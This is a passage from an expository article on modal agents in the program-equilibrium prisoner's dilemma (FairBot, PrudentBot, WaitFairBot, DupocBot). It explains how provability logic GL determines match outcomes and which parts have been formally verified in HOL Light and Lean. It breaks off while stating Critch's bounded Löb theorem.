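Let PrudentBot(a, b) search for a proof in PA+a that its opponent cooperates with it, and for a proof in PA+b that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Against DefectBot, this agent cooperates at ranks 0 to a and defects at all higher ranks. A second agent, PrudentBot(c, d), ignores ranks below d when it checks how the first plays against DefectBot, so the first passes only if d is greater than a. By the same reasoning, the second passes only if b is greater than c. PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) therefore defect against each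 other, while PrudentBot(0, 100) cooperates with both PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(99, 1000). The program can settle any one of these matches, but there are infinitely many pairs, so covering them all requires a proof.

### What has to hold besides the program's output

Suppose the program reports that two agents cooperate. Four things must hold before this tells us how two real programs would behave:

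1. The Haskell code carries out the rank-by-rank calculation correctly.
2. The value on which the calculation settles is the truth value of the corresponding sentence of arithmetic.
3. The agents' source code satisfies the modal equations that someone typed in.
4. PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.

Running the program mainly tests whether the code is correct. The authors had hand proofs of the same matches, so a disagreement would have exposed a mistake in either the code or the proofs. Agreement on a few small matches doesn't rule out a bug that appears only with more boxes or more third parties, and the published accounts mention no proof that the code is correct. This gap is the least serious, because anyone can redo a small match by hand.

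The hand proofs work directly in PA, without Kripke frames, so their agreement with the program is also some evidence that the settled value is the true one, at least for those matches. It is no evidence for the remaining two assumptions, because both methods start from the same equations and rely on the same axioms.

### Why the settled value is the true one

In *Modal combat*, an agent cooperates if the solution of its equation is arithmetically true. The program computes truth values only on a chain of worlds, so a proof on paper has to connect those values to arithmetical truth.

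Let φ be a letterless sentence that is true at every rank from n on. Then the implication ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is true at every rank. GL therefore proves it, and so does PA, as with the systems PA+n. Since PA is sound, the implication is true.

It remains to show that its premise, ¬□ⁿ⊥, is true. For n = 0 it is just ¬⊥. For larger n, suppose □ⁿ⊥ were true. Then PA would prove □ⁿ⁻¹⊥, and since PA proves only truths, □ⁿ⁻¹⊥ would also be true. Repeating this removes one box at a time until ⊥ would have to be true, which is impossible. So the premise is true, and therefore φ is true.

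If φ is false from n on, the same argument applied to ¬φ shows that φ is false in arithmetic. Every letterless sentence is either always true or always false from some n on, so the last row of the table always gives its truth value in arithmetic. Since PA proves [X(Y) = C] equivalent to the letterless solution of the match, the last row also shows whether X cooperates with Y.

The argument relies less on PA's soundness than it seems to. The axioms of GL, read as statements about provability in PA, are true even if PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything and Löb's axiom then holds trivially. The rules of GL preserve this truth, so the implication ¬□ⁿ⊥ → φ is true whether or not PA is consistent. The only assumption is ¬□ⁿ⊥. For two FairBots n is 0, so their cooperation needs no assumption.

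### Where Solovay's theorem comes in

Descriptions of GL usually emphasize a much harder result, the arithmetical completeness theorem that Robert Solovay published in 1976. It is the converse of arithmetical soundness. If PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing a formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic, then GL proves the formula. Together, the two theorems show that GL captures exactly how the standard provability predicate behaves (Saitou and Noguchi 2026, *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*).

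Variables make this difficult. Take p → □p, "if p is true, p is provable". PA proves this when p is ⊤ or ⊥, but GL does not prove the formula, so by Solovay's theorem there is some sentence of arithmetic for which PA does not prove the implication. To find such sentences in general, Solovay started from a finite frame where the formula fails and built one sentence of arithmetic for each world, so that what PA can prove about these sentences matches which worlds are accessible from which.

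A letterless sentence has no variables to replace, so the converse has a short proof. Suppose GL does not prove the letterless sentence φ, and let m be the lowest rank at which φ is false. Then □φ is true at ranks 0 to m and false at every higher rank. The same is true of □ᵐ⁺¹⊥, so GL proves the two equivalent. If PA proved φ, □φ would be true, and so would □ᵐ⁺¹⊥. But □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ is false by the argument above, so PA does not prove φ.

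Solovay's theorem isn't needed to establish the outcome of a match, or to show that a particular system cannot prove that outcome. Barasz and colleagues don't need it for their general theorems either, because they always argue from GL to PA.

Solovay's theorem would be useful for showing that two agents' formulas differ for some unknown opponent, but often one can name the opponent. A commenter on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* compares FairBot with an agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation (□□q instead of □q). Both are unexploitable and cooperate with themselves, but PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and defects against the other agent. The other agent's move against DefectBot is □□⊥, so PrudentBot's second test fails because it would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency.

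### From source code to equations

The program's user supplies formulas and must already know that they describe the agents. The agents in the 2014 paper fit their descriptions almost by definition, because they are formulas of arithmetic built to satisfy their equations, but they can't be run as programs.

Barasz and colleagues say that proofs about programs that call on each other are difficult and untidy because they depend on delicate bounds on proof length. They therefore prove their theorems about formulas instead, and call the substitution a "bait-and-switch". They justify this by saying that logicians know versions of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which an interested reader could use to construct the runnable agents and recover all the theorems. In the workshop version, LaVictoire and colleagues let the agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether a sentence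 is provable. Neither version includes the bounded proofs.

Critch (2016) studied bounded agents in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* because real systems have limited memory and processing speed. When a program's proof search is limited, its equation contains □ₖ in place of □, and the 2014 program does not compute with □ₖ.

Even for ideal agents, an equation can be true and still be the wrong one to enter. Consider an agent W that cooperates when PA is consistent and PA proves that its opponent cooperates:

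[W(X) = C] ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □[X(W) = C]

The correct equation for W against itself is p ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □p. At rank 0, ¬□⊥ is false, so p is false. At every higher rank, □p requires p to be true at rank 0, so □p and p are both false, and W defects against itself. Because PA is consistent, ¬□⊥ is true, and W cooperates with exactly those opponents that PA proves to cooperate with it, as FairBot's rule requires. Someone might therefore leave out ¬□⊥ and enter FairBot's equation, p ↔ □p, for which the program would report cooperation.

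This is why the definition of a modal agent requires PA to prove the equivalence between the agent's move and its formula. Necessitation allows the equivalence inside a box, where the opponent's reasoning takes place, only if PA proves it.

### Unexploitability against every opponent

Running a program cannot support the assumption that PA is sound, although few mathematicians doubt it. PA's axioms are true of the ordinary natural numbers, and its rules lead from truths to truths. The assumption matters most for the claim that FairBot is unexploitable.

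Barasz and colleagues assume soundness here, while LaVictoire's announcement assumes only that the proof system is consistent. Both are right because they consider different opponents. LaVictoire was describing programs that halt. If such a program returned D, a step-by-step record of its run would give a proof in PA that it returns D. A proof in PA that it returns C would then make PA inconsistent.

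In the paper, an opponent can be any formula of arithmetic, and a consistent proof system is no longer enough to protect FairBot from exploitation. One example is the FairBot that searches for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". This system is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, yet it proves a falsehood, □⊥. An opponent that cooperates if and only if □⊥ is true always defects, since PA is consistent. But the system proves that this opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and gets 0.

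For a small enough class of agents, it is possible to find every unexploitable member. The commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* does this for agents that consult no third party and put no box inside another. Let Q be "the opponent cooperates with this agent". The agent's formula can then use only □Q, □¬Q and □⊥, which leaves four situations to tell apart:

| What PA proves | Move of an unexploitable agent | Reason |
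|---|---|---|
| Q but not ¬Q | either | Q is true, so the opponent cooperates |
| ¬Q but not Q | defect | DefectBot is such an opponent |
| neither | defect | an opponent that cooperates if and only if □⊥ falls here, and it defects |
| everything | either | this never happens, because PA is consistent |

The two free choices give four agents, with the formulas ⊥, □⊥, ¬□⊥ ∧ □Q and □Q. The first two never cooperate, and the third is the agent W from above, which defects against itself. Only FairBot, □Q, cooperates with a copy of itself. FairBot is no longer unique if nested boxes are allowed, because the agent with formula □□Q also cooperates with itself.

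### Why no modal agent is the best one

PrudentBot scores higher than FairBot against CooperateBot and does as well against FairBot and itself. No agent is the best possible if any program may enter, because for any agent X somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues therefore ask whether PrudentBot might be optimal among modal agents, and describe three obstacles.

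One obstacle is that modal agents can punish each other for good play. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It rewards CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents X and Y behave differently against some modal agent V, there is a modal agent Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y. Barasz and colleagues state this without a proof, but the ranks supply one. Say that X cooperates with V and Y defects, and let n be a rank by which both moves have settled. Define Z by

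[Z(A) = C] ↔ □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → [A(V) = C]).

The implication holds at every rank when A = X, so Z cooperates with X. It fails at rank n when A = Y, so the box is false at all higher ranks and Z defects against Y. If X defects against V and Y cooperates, replacing C with D on the right-hand side gives the same result. So unless an agent behaves exactly like its rival, some third agent cooperates with the rival and defects against the agent.

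A reader of LaVictoire's announcement found a related conflict. UnfairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X defects against UnfairBot. No modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate with it, because PA would have to prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot and defects against UnfairBot. Both statements would then hold at rank 0, but every box is true there, so a modal agent makes the same move against everyone. LaVictoire concluded more generally that if PA proves that a modal agent cooperates with one opponent, PA cannot prove that it defects against another.

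Modal agents also can't distinguish between opponents that behave alike but have different source code. JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. It treats every X just as FairBot does, regardless of how X treats JustBot. A program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code therefore gets 4 by defecting against JustBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot this way, because JustBot and FairBot behave alike.

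The remaining obstacle is that a modal agent can look only finitely far up the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. WaitFairBot_K, written W_K here, has the equation

[W_K(X) = C] ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(W_K) = C]).

W_0 is the agent W from above. The claim is that if a modal agent X defects against DefectBot, then X and W_K do not both cooperate once K is large enough. This is the result for which the paper has only hints in a footnote. A short argument on the chain proves it:

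1. W_K defects against everyone at ranks 0 to K, because □ᴷ⁺¹⊥ is true there.
2. A box depends only on lower ranks. Up to rank K + 1, X's tests therefore have the same results against W_K as against DefectBot, and X makes the same move.
3. X defects against DefectBot from some rank n on. If K is at least n, X defects against W_K at rank K.
4. ¬□ᴷ⊥ is true at rank K, so the implication in W_K's equation fails there. Its box is false at every higher rank.
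5. Steps 1 and 4 together cover all ranks, so W_K defects against X.

For any given K, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) is a modal agent that defects against DefectBot and still reaches mutual cooperation with W_K, but no single modal agent does both for every K.

The footnote suggests proving something stronger, that X also defects against W_K. This is false for some agents that consult third parties. Let X cooperate unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. X defects against DefectBot at every rank, so any K above 0 should be large enough. With K = 1 the moves are:

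| Rank | W_1 against CooperateBot | X against W_1 | W_1 against X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | D | D | D |
| 1 | D | D | D |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 | C | C | D |
| 4 | C | C | D |

X cooperates while W_1 defects. The claim in the body of the paper still holds, since the two do not cooperate mutually, but the argument sketched in the footnote would not have proved it for this agent. Running this one match in the 2014 program could have exposed the error, but establishing the claim itself requires an argument that covers every X.

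## Which parts have proof assistants checked for agents with unlimited proof search?

Proof assistants have checked most of the logic on which modal agents rest, largely in projects about provability itself. The work on GL and its frames, which determine the outcome of a match once someone has written down the equations, came first, in a proof assistant called HOL Light. The work on PA, whose theorems the boxes refer to, was incomplete until 2024, when a Lean project completed it.

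### GL and its finite frames in HOL Light

Maggesi and Perini Brogi proved in HOL Light that GL is complete for finite frames. GL proves a formula exactly when the formula is true at every world of every finite frame whose relation is transitive and in which no world sees itself. (In a finite frame these conditions already exclude an infinite ascending chain. The chain would have to return to some world, and by transitivity that world would see itself.)

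One direction only requires checking that GL's axioms are true in such frames and that its rules preserve truth. For the other direction, suppose GL does not prove A. One then has to build a finite frame with a world where A is false. For many modal logics, logicians use a single large frame whose worlds are the maximal consistent sets of formulas, meaning consistent sets that become contradictory if one adds any further formula. This doesn't work for GL. Take the following infinite list of statements about a world:

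- Some visible world makes p₀ true.
- Every visible world where p₀ is true sees one where p₁ is true.
- Every visible world where p₁ is true sees one where p₂ is true, and so on.

Any finite part of the list can hold at a world in one of GL's frames. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many members of the list, so the whole list is consistent in GL. But the whole list forces an infinite ascending chain, so no world in any of GL's frames satisfies it.

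Maggesi and Perini Brogi therefore adapted a textbook proof by George Boolos that uses only the subformulas of A and their negations. A world is a maximal consistent list of these formulas, so there are finitely many worlds. World w sees world x if two conditions hold:

1. For every □D in w, both D and □D are in x.
2. Some □E is in x but not in w.

The second condition prevents any world from seeing itself. Löb's axiom is needed when w contains ¬□B, because w must then see a world where B is false. The candidate world contains □B, ¬B, and both D and □D for every □D in w. If these formulas were inconsistent, GL would prove that the Ds and □Ds imply □B → B. Boxing both sides would show that the □Ds imply □(□B → B), and therefore □B by Löb's axiom. Then w would be inconsistent, since it contains the □Ds and ¬□B. So the candidate world exists, and w sees it because □B is in the candidate but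 not in w.

This argument depends on derivations inside GL that textbooks often only sketch. HOL Light requires complete derivations, and its automation found only a few of them, so the two authors had to supply the rest.

A completeness theorem for finite frames also gives a decision procedure in principle, by trying every frame up to a certain size. That would take exponential memory, whereas deciding GL requires only polynomial memory. Maggesi and Perini Brogi instead programmed a search based on a calculus by Negri, in which each line has the form "A is true at world x" or "x sees y". To test A, the search assumes that A is false at some world and works out the consequences from the truth conditions. When □B is false at x, it adds a new world y, visible from x, where B is false and □B is true. Such a world exists because every ascending chain ends, so some visible world where B is false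 sees no other world where B is false.

If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, HOL Light produces the theorem that GL proves A. If a branch remains open, the procedure prints the information needed to construct a frame where A is false. HOL Light's kernel checks every inference in a successful search, so a bug in the search code cannot produce a false theorem.

### Matches as theorems of GL

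A procedure of this kind could replace the Haskell program by two of Barasz and colleagues, or at least check its answers. The procedure takes a single formula, so the equations for a match have to go in as premises. They must hold at the world in question and at every world visible from it. Write ⊡A for A ∧ □A. For FairBot against DefectBot, with p for FairBot's move and q for DefectBot's, the premises are

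E = ⊡(p ↔ □q) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ ⊥).

There are three natural questions to ask about p:

| Formula | What the procedure would return |
|---|---|
| E → p | A countermodel with two worlds, one seeing the other. At the world that sees the other, p is false. |
| E → ¬p | A countermodel with one world, which sees nothing. There p is true. |
| E → (¬□⊥ → ¬p) | A theorem. |

The two countermodels are the first two rows of FairBot's table against DefectBot, and the theorem corresponds to the proof in PA+1 that FairBot defects.

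The same method covers every match between modal agents. The fast, unverified calculation runs from rank 0 upward and gives a move and a rank n from which that move no longer changes. The GL procedure then tries to prove E → (¬□ⁿ⊥ → p) if the move is cooperation, or E → (¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬p) if it is defection. If the calculation was right, this formula is a theorem of GL, because in any finite frame the equations fix p at each world according to the world's rank. If a bug in the Haskell code produced the wrong move, the formula would not be a theorem and the procedure would return a countermodel.

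The procedure is slower than the calculation by ranks, which only fills in a table, because it has to handle arbitrary formulas of GL. For a tournament, it would be better to prove the calculation by ranks correct once, in a proof assistant, and then run it without checking each match.

Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito used Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, to verify an algorithm that removes the cut rule from proofs in a calculus for GL. The cut rule lets a proof use an intermediate lemma.

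None of these theorems is about arithmetic. HOL Light can certify that GL proves E → p, but "PA proves that FairBot cooperates" is a claim about a particular formula that expresses provability in PA. To derive the second claim from the first, somebody has to construct that formula and verify that it satisfies GL's axioms.

### Incompleteness theorems with something missing

Löb's theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depend on the same three derivability conditions, so anyone who has fully formalized one in a proof assistant can easily prove the other. According to Saitou and Noguchi, Shankar began mechanizing the incompleteness theorems in 1986. They find that later versions either worked with abstract conditions or did not carry out the whole proof within arithmetic.

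O'Connor's version assumed, as axioms, several facts that the second theorem needs, so the kernel checked only that the theorem follows if those facts are assumed. Paulson proved the second theorem in the proof assistant Isabelle, for a theory of hereditarily finite sets instead of arithmetic. These are the sets built from the empty set in finitely many steps, such as {∅, {∅}}. Formulas and proofs are easier to represent as sets than as numbers. Bailitis later added Löb's theorem to Paulson's work and also proved it in Rocq.

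FairBot needs a theory with a provability predicate and a diagonal lemma. Paulson's theory of finite sets has both, so two FairBots written in it would cooperate by the same argument. But the claims of Barasz and colleagues are about PA, so a full verification would have to include a translation between PA and theories of finite sets, which logicians know how to do.

### An abstract provability predicate

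Saitou and Noguchi wrote their proofs in Lean 4 as part of the Formalized Formal Logic project. According to its page, the project's main library, *Foundation*, includes first-order, propositional, intuitionistic and modal logic, arithmetic, and provability logic.

The formalization starts with an abstract definition of a provability predicate, using two theories, T₀ and T, where T contains T₀. A provability predicate is a formula of arithmetic □ such that if T ⊢ σ, then T₀ ⊢ □σ. This is necessitation split between two theories. Distribution and inner necessitation, both as theorems of T₀, are optional, as is Kreisel's condition that T ⊢ □σ implies T ⊢ σ. Each theorem states which conditions it needs.

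The two theories suit PrudentBot because its second test searches for a proof in PA+1, while its opponent reasons about that test in PA. T would be PA+1 and T₀ would be PA.

Proving Löb's theorem requires distribution, inner necessitation and a diagonal lemma for T₀. Saitou and Noguchi derive both the theorem and its formalized version, T₀ ⊢ □(□σ → σ) → □σ, which is Löb's axiom read as a statement of arithmetic. The formalized version and the derivability conditions together imply that GL is arithmetically sound.

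The abstract version does not yet show that a suitable predicate exists, and some unsuitable ones satisfy its hypotheses. For example, a formula that is true of every number, such as x = x, satisfies all three derivability conditions. If □ were defined by such a formula, every test would succeed and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. Kreisel's condition excludes such a formula, because T would prove □⊥ without proving ⊥.

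Rosser's predicate fails in the opposite way. It is true of σ if some number codes a proof of σ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬σ. If PA is consistent, no sentence has both kinds of proof, so Rosser's predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one. Yet Saitou and Noguchi verified in Lean that PA proves its own consistency when consistency is stated with Rosser's predicate. If □ stands for this predicate, PA proves □⊥ → ⊥ without proving ⊥, so Löb's theorem fails. Rosser's predicate must therefore violate distribution or inner necessitation. A FairBot that used it would respond to the same proofs as the ordinary FairBot, but the argument that it cooperates with itself would no longer work.

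A formula must be true of the right sentences, and PA must also be able to prove the right things about it. Showing the second requires writing the formula out and checking the conditions one at a time.

### Building the predicate over IΣ₁

Saitou and Noguchi build the standard predicate in IΣ₁, a theory much weaker than PA. A Σ₁ sentence, such as "some number codes a proof of φ", has the form "some number has property P", where a finite calculation can check whether a given number has P. IΣ₁ has the basic rules for addition, multiplication and order, but allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas. PA has the same rules but allows induction for all formulas, so it proves everything IΣ₁ proves.

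The language has no symbols for sets, lists or exponents. The library represents a finite set by the binary digits of a number, where x belongs to y if digit x of y is 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, so it stands for the set {0, 2, 3}. Referring to digits requires powers of 2, so exponentiation must first be defined using only addition and multiplication. The formula that does this is very hard to read, and Saitou and Noguchi print it in full as a figure.

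Terms, formulas and proofs are all built step by step from smaller ones. A general lemma turns any such step-by-step definition into a formula of arithmetic and provides an induction principle for the objects it describes, so each kind of object doesn't need its own construction.

A direct proof of the derivability conditions would mean writing out formal derivations in IΣ₁. Saitou and Noguchi point out that the second incompleteness theorem would require working in a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system. They avoid this with Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, by which a sentence that is true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They pick an arbitrary model V of IΣ₁ and reason about it in Lean as an algebraist reasons about an arbitrary ring. V may contain infinitely large "numbers", so induction is allowed only for properties defined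 by a Σ₁ formula or the negation of one. Each use of induction therefore requires a check that the property has such a definition, and an automatic search tool in Lean does most of these checks.

Inner necessitation shows how this works:

1. Suppose □φ is true in V.
2. □φ is a Σ₁ sentence.
3. Any Σ₁ sentence that is true in V is also provable "according to V", meaning that V contains a number that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof" of it. Proving this is the hard part.
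4. So □□φ is true in V.
5. V was an arbitrary model, so IΣ₁ ⊢ □φ → □□φ by the completeness theorem.

Step 5 shows that a derivation exists but gives no bound on its length. Length doesn't matter for FairBot, whose search is unlimited, but it does for DupocBot(k), so the limited-search theory that Duclaux and colleagues built on *Foundation* has to account for length separately.

The library already contains a few theorems about the size of proofs. Choose a computable function f and a number e, and let G be a sentence equivalent to "no proof of G has a code below f(e)". If G had such a proof, PA would prove a falsehood, so G is true, and every proof of G has a code of at least f(e). PA does prove G, because the proof only requires checking finitely many numbers. With a fast-growing f and e around a billion, no human could write down or read a proof of G. Similarly, an agent with a limited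 search can miss a true sentence that PA proves, because the proofs are beyond its search limit.

### The diagonal lemma and the definition of an agent

The Lean proof of the diagonal lemma constructs a self-referring sentence B for a property θ. It defines D(x) as the formula "putting the number x into formula number x gives a sentence with property θ". D has a code number, d, and the proof defines B as D(d). B therefore refers to the sentence obtained by putting d into formula number d. Since formula number d is D, that sentence is D(d), which is B itself.

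Modal agents need slightly more than the lemma itself, because an agent is a formula with a free variable for its opponent. Saitou and Noguchi prove two extensions. One gives several sentences at once, each of which can mention the codes of all the others. The other gives a formula with free variables that mentions its own code.

They need such variants for Solovay's theorem, but the second is also what the definition of FairBot requires. With it, a Lean user could prove that FairBot cooperates with itself in four steps:

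1. Apply the lemma to "PA proves the sentence that results from putting the code f into formula number x". The lemma returns a formula F(x), and PA proves that F(x) holds if and only if PA proves the sentence that results from putting F's code into formula number x. This F is FairBot.
2. Put F's own code in for x. PA can carry out the substitution, so the resulting sentence φ satisfies PA ⊢ φ ↔ □φ.
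3. Löb's theorem gives PA ⊢ φ.
4. The natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms, so φ is true.

With this definition, the modal equation for FairBot is itself a theorem in Lean, so nobody has to enter it on trust.

Proving that FairBot is unexploitable requires even less, because the proof uses only FairBot's definition and the soundness of PA. A single theorem in Lean can cover every opponent by quantifying over all formulas of arithmetic with one free variable. Lean's logic is stronger than PA and can prove that PA is sound.

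### Solovay's theorem and the value at high ranks

The deepest result in the Lean library is Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem. To get a sentence of arithmetic for each world of a finite frame, Solovay added a new starting world and described a walk through the frame. At each step n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the walk moves from its current world to a visible world j if n codes a proof that the walk does not end at j. The sentence for each world states that the walk ends there. Because the rule for the walk refers to proofs about where it ends, these sentences depend on one another, and defining them takes a strong form of the diagonal lemma.

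Since PA is sound, the walk never leaves its starting point. If it did, it would end at some world j, which it could have entered only if PA had proved that it does not end there. But PA cannot prove that the walk stays at its starting point, because to do so it would have to prove its own consistency. This limit on what PA can prove lets the sentences reproduce the structure of the frame.

The walk needs a frame with a root, a world that sees all the others. The HOL Light completeness theorem is stated for finite frames without requiring a root, so Saitou and Noguchi prove in Lean that GL is also complete for finite frames with a root, and for trees.

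They also prove a more general theorem, due to Visser, that covers theories which prove falsehoods. The height of a theory T is the smallest n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥, with □ read as provability in T. If there is no such n, the height is infinite. When T has finite height n, the modal formulas whose every instance T proves are the theorems of GL with □ⁿ⊥ added. When the height is infinite, they are the theorems of GL alone. PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the theory behind the exploitable FairBot discussed earlier, has height 1. Adding □⊥ to GL makes every boxed formula a theorem, so this theory proves that every proof search in it succeeds.

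PA proves no false Σ₁ sentence, so it has infinite height, and every sentence in the series □⊥, □□⊥, … is false. Showing that the last row of a match table gives the true outcome required only this assumption about PA.

A second theorem by Solovay, also in the library, covers the general case. Let S be GL plus every formula of the form □A → A. For a sound theory T, S proves a formula exactly when all its arithmetical instances are true. Saitou and Noguchi also show that S proves a formula exactly when the formula is true from some point on in every chain built by starting from a finite frame and adding worlds one after another, each seeing all the worlds added before it. If the finite frame has only one world, the result is the familiar chain 0, 1, 2, …. The choice of finite frame does not affect the value a letterless sentence settles on. Together, the two theorems therefore establish in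 Lean that a letterless sentence is true in arithmetic if and only if its value settles on "true".

This uses a much bigger theorem than the task requires, since a short argument was enough on paper. But the bigger theorem is already in Lean, and the short argument would still have to be formalized.

### Fixed points in Lean

Solving the equations for a match requires the fixed-point theorem of GL. Saitou and Noguchi derive it from interpolation, the result that if GL proves A → B, then GL also proves A → C and C → B for some formula C whose variables all appear in both A and B.

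To solve p ↔ A(p), where every p in A(p) is inside a box, one writes the same equation a second time with a new variable q. GL proves that the two solutions agree, which one can arrange as

(⊡(p ↔ A(p)) ∧ p) → (⊡(q ↔ A(q)) → q).

The left side doesn't contain q and the right side doesn't contain p, so the interpolant C contains neither. The left half gives ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (p → C). In the right half one can replace q with p, which gives ⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (C → p). So GL proves

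⊡(p ↔ A(p)) → (p ↔ C),

and C is the solution. For a FairBot playing itself, A(p) is □p and C is equivalent to ⊤.

Substituting a sentence of arithmetic for p in this form of the result gives the uniqueness of solutions in PA that the match tables rely on. The Lean theorem for fixed points instead compares C with other modal formulas that solve the equation, so an application to agents would have to use the version with the equation as a premise.

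Lean can compute C from a derivation in the library's calculus, but it doesn't search for the derivation, so a user has to enter it by hand. Saitou and Noguchi also mechanized Negri's calculus, which the HOL Light procedure uses. Lean's kernel has checked that the search always ends, while the HOL Light version relies on a proof on paper for this. They concede that the HOL Light version has the advantage in practice, since it runs and proves theorems automatically, while the Lean version exists only as a mathematical object and can't be used as a tool.

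HOL Light can decide a match automatically, but the result is a theorem about GL rather than PA. The Lean library can carry a theorem of GL over to PA, but someone has to supply the GL proof. One way to combine these abilities would be to write the calculation by ranks in Lean and prove it correct there, since the library already contains the facts about chains, GL and arithmetic that the proof needs.

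Saitou and Noguchi also include □A → □□A as an axiom of GL, although it follows from the other axioms, because they found its derivation a tedious puzzle. This doesn't change which formulas are theorems.

### Dates, gaps and the use of AI

The public history of the code shows when each proof first contained no "sorry", Lean's mark for a missing step:

| Theorem | First complete in Lean |
|---|---|
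| Gödel's first incompleteness theorem | 4 September 2024 |
| Gödel's second incompleteness theorem | 4 September 2024 |
| Solovay's arithmetical completeness theorem | 6 April 2025 |

Saitou and Noguchi believe that their proofs of the incompleteness theorems are the first full ones entirely within arithmetic, and that nobody had mechanized Solovay's theorem before. Two side results in provability logic, which modal agents don't need, still have gaps. One concerns a logic between GL and S, and the other would replace the many substitutions in Solovay's theorem with a single one that works for all formulas.

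The authors say that the three main proofs contained no AI-generated code when first completed, and they name the versions of the code in which readers can verify this. Some other proofs in modal and provability logic did use AI assistance. Whether AI was used matters less for the proofs, which the kernel checks, than for the definitions, whose meaning it does not check. The most important of these is the formula for "provable in PA". The theorems offer some reassurance about it, because a formula that satisfies the three derivability conditions and Kreisel's condition cannot be the trivial predicate or Rosser's.

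### Berns's library of modal agents

A. M. Berns's Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) includes a part called ModalAgents, which Duclaux and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work to their own. By their account, it formalizes the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues with unbounded provability. It has no proof lengths, no evaluator (a function that runs one program on another) and no treatment of agents that see only part of their opponent's code.

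That description does not show how much the library proves, because "unbounded provability" fits two different designs. In one, an agent is a modal formula and its moves are values on a chain of worlds. A library built this way could contain every match table and general results like the one about WaitFairBot, whose proof uses only ranks. It would still need a theorem connecting GL to PA to establish anything about provability in arithmetic. In the other design, an agent is a formula of PA, as in the four-step proof for FairBot, and its equation is a theorem. Duclaux and colleagues do not specify which design Berns chose or which of the 2014 theorems the library proves.

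In neither design would the agents be programs that a computer can run, because their proof searches have no limit.

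## What changes when agents can search only proofs of limited length?

The 2014 agents can't be run because their proof searches have no stopping point. A program can list PA's proofs and return C when it finds one showing that its opponent cooperates. If no such proof exists, as when FairBot plays DefectBot, the program searches forever and never returns D.

Barasz and colleagues left the runnable versions to the reader, and in 2021 they added a note to their paper acknowledging that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. When MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, announced his bounded theorem, it recalled that some readers had objected to the infinite methods and doubted that all the results would hold for finite computation. Critch had been suspicious too. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, he writes that several people told him they expected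 bounded agents to cooperate in the same way, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof, and that a claim is sometimes hard to write up because it is false.

### A search that ends

DupocBot(k) has FairBot's definition with a bounded box:

[DupocBot(k)(X) = C] ↔ □ₖ[X(DupocBot(k)) = C]

The budget k limits a proof's length in characters. In the Python code of Critch and colleagues, the agent goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a proof that the opponent cooperates. It returns C at the first such proof and D if it finds none. The code uses an alphabet of 100 printable characters, so there are about 100ᵏ strings to check. The search always ends, but with k = 40 it could require checking about 10⁸⁰ strings.

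The budget matters even against the simplest opponents. DupocBot(10) defects against CooperateBot because a proof that CooperateBot cooperates doesn't fit into 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, the proof fits easily and DupocBot cooperates. Like FairBot, DupocBot(k) is unexploitable for any budget k if the proof system is sound.

Most people expect DupocBot(k) to defect against itself, because a proof that it cooperates would seemingly have to contain another such proof, which would have to contain a third, and so on.

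Critch and colleagues describe two other lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer. One works upward from smaller budgets, as in a repeated game. It fails because DupocBot(k) never checks what DupocBot(j) does for a smaller j. The other starts from the observation that cooperation and defection both look self-consistent, and concludes that a program which has to halt will default to D because no short proof settles the question. But a short proof does exist, so the default doesn't apply.

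### Why the theorem needs a parameter

Let S be the agents' proof system, which may be PA or an extension of it. The natural guess at a bounded Löb's theorem replaces □ with □ₖ for one fixed k, giving "if S ⊢ □ₖφ → φ, then S ⊢ φ."

Löb's theorem fails if □ is simply replaced by □ₖ, because S can prove □ₖφ → φ without proving φ. If S is consistent, none of the finitely many strings of up to k characters proves a contradiction, and a proof in S can check them one by one. So S proves ¬□ₖ⊥, which is the same as □ₖ⊥ → ⊥, but S doesn't prove ⊥. Similarly, for every sentence φ that has no proof of up to k characters, S proves ¬□ₖφ by the same check, and □ₖφ → φ follows.

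S can't do this for all k in a single proof, since "for all k, ¬□ₖ⊥" is the consistency of S. Critch's theorem therefore has a hypothesis about all large budgets at once. He published the proof first in the 2016 preprint and then in a journal as Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*.

The theorem involves three functions of numbers. The first is a formula p(k) with one free variable k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself". The second, f, is an increasing computable function that gives the budget for proofs of p(k). The third is the proof expansion function e. Given any proof of n characters, one can write a second proof, of at most e(n) characters, which shows that the first is valid. The growth condition is

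f(k) ≻ e(O(lg k)),

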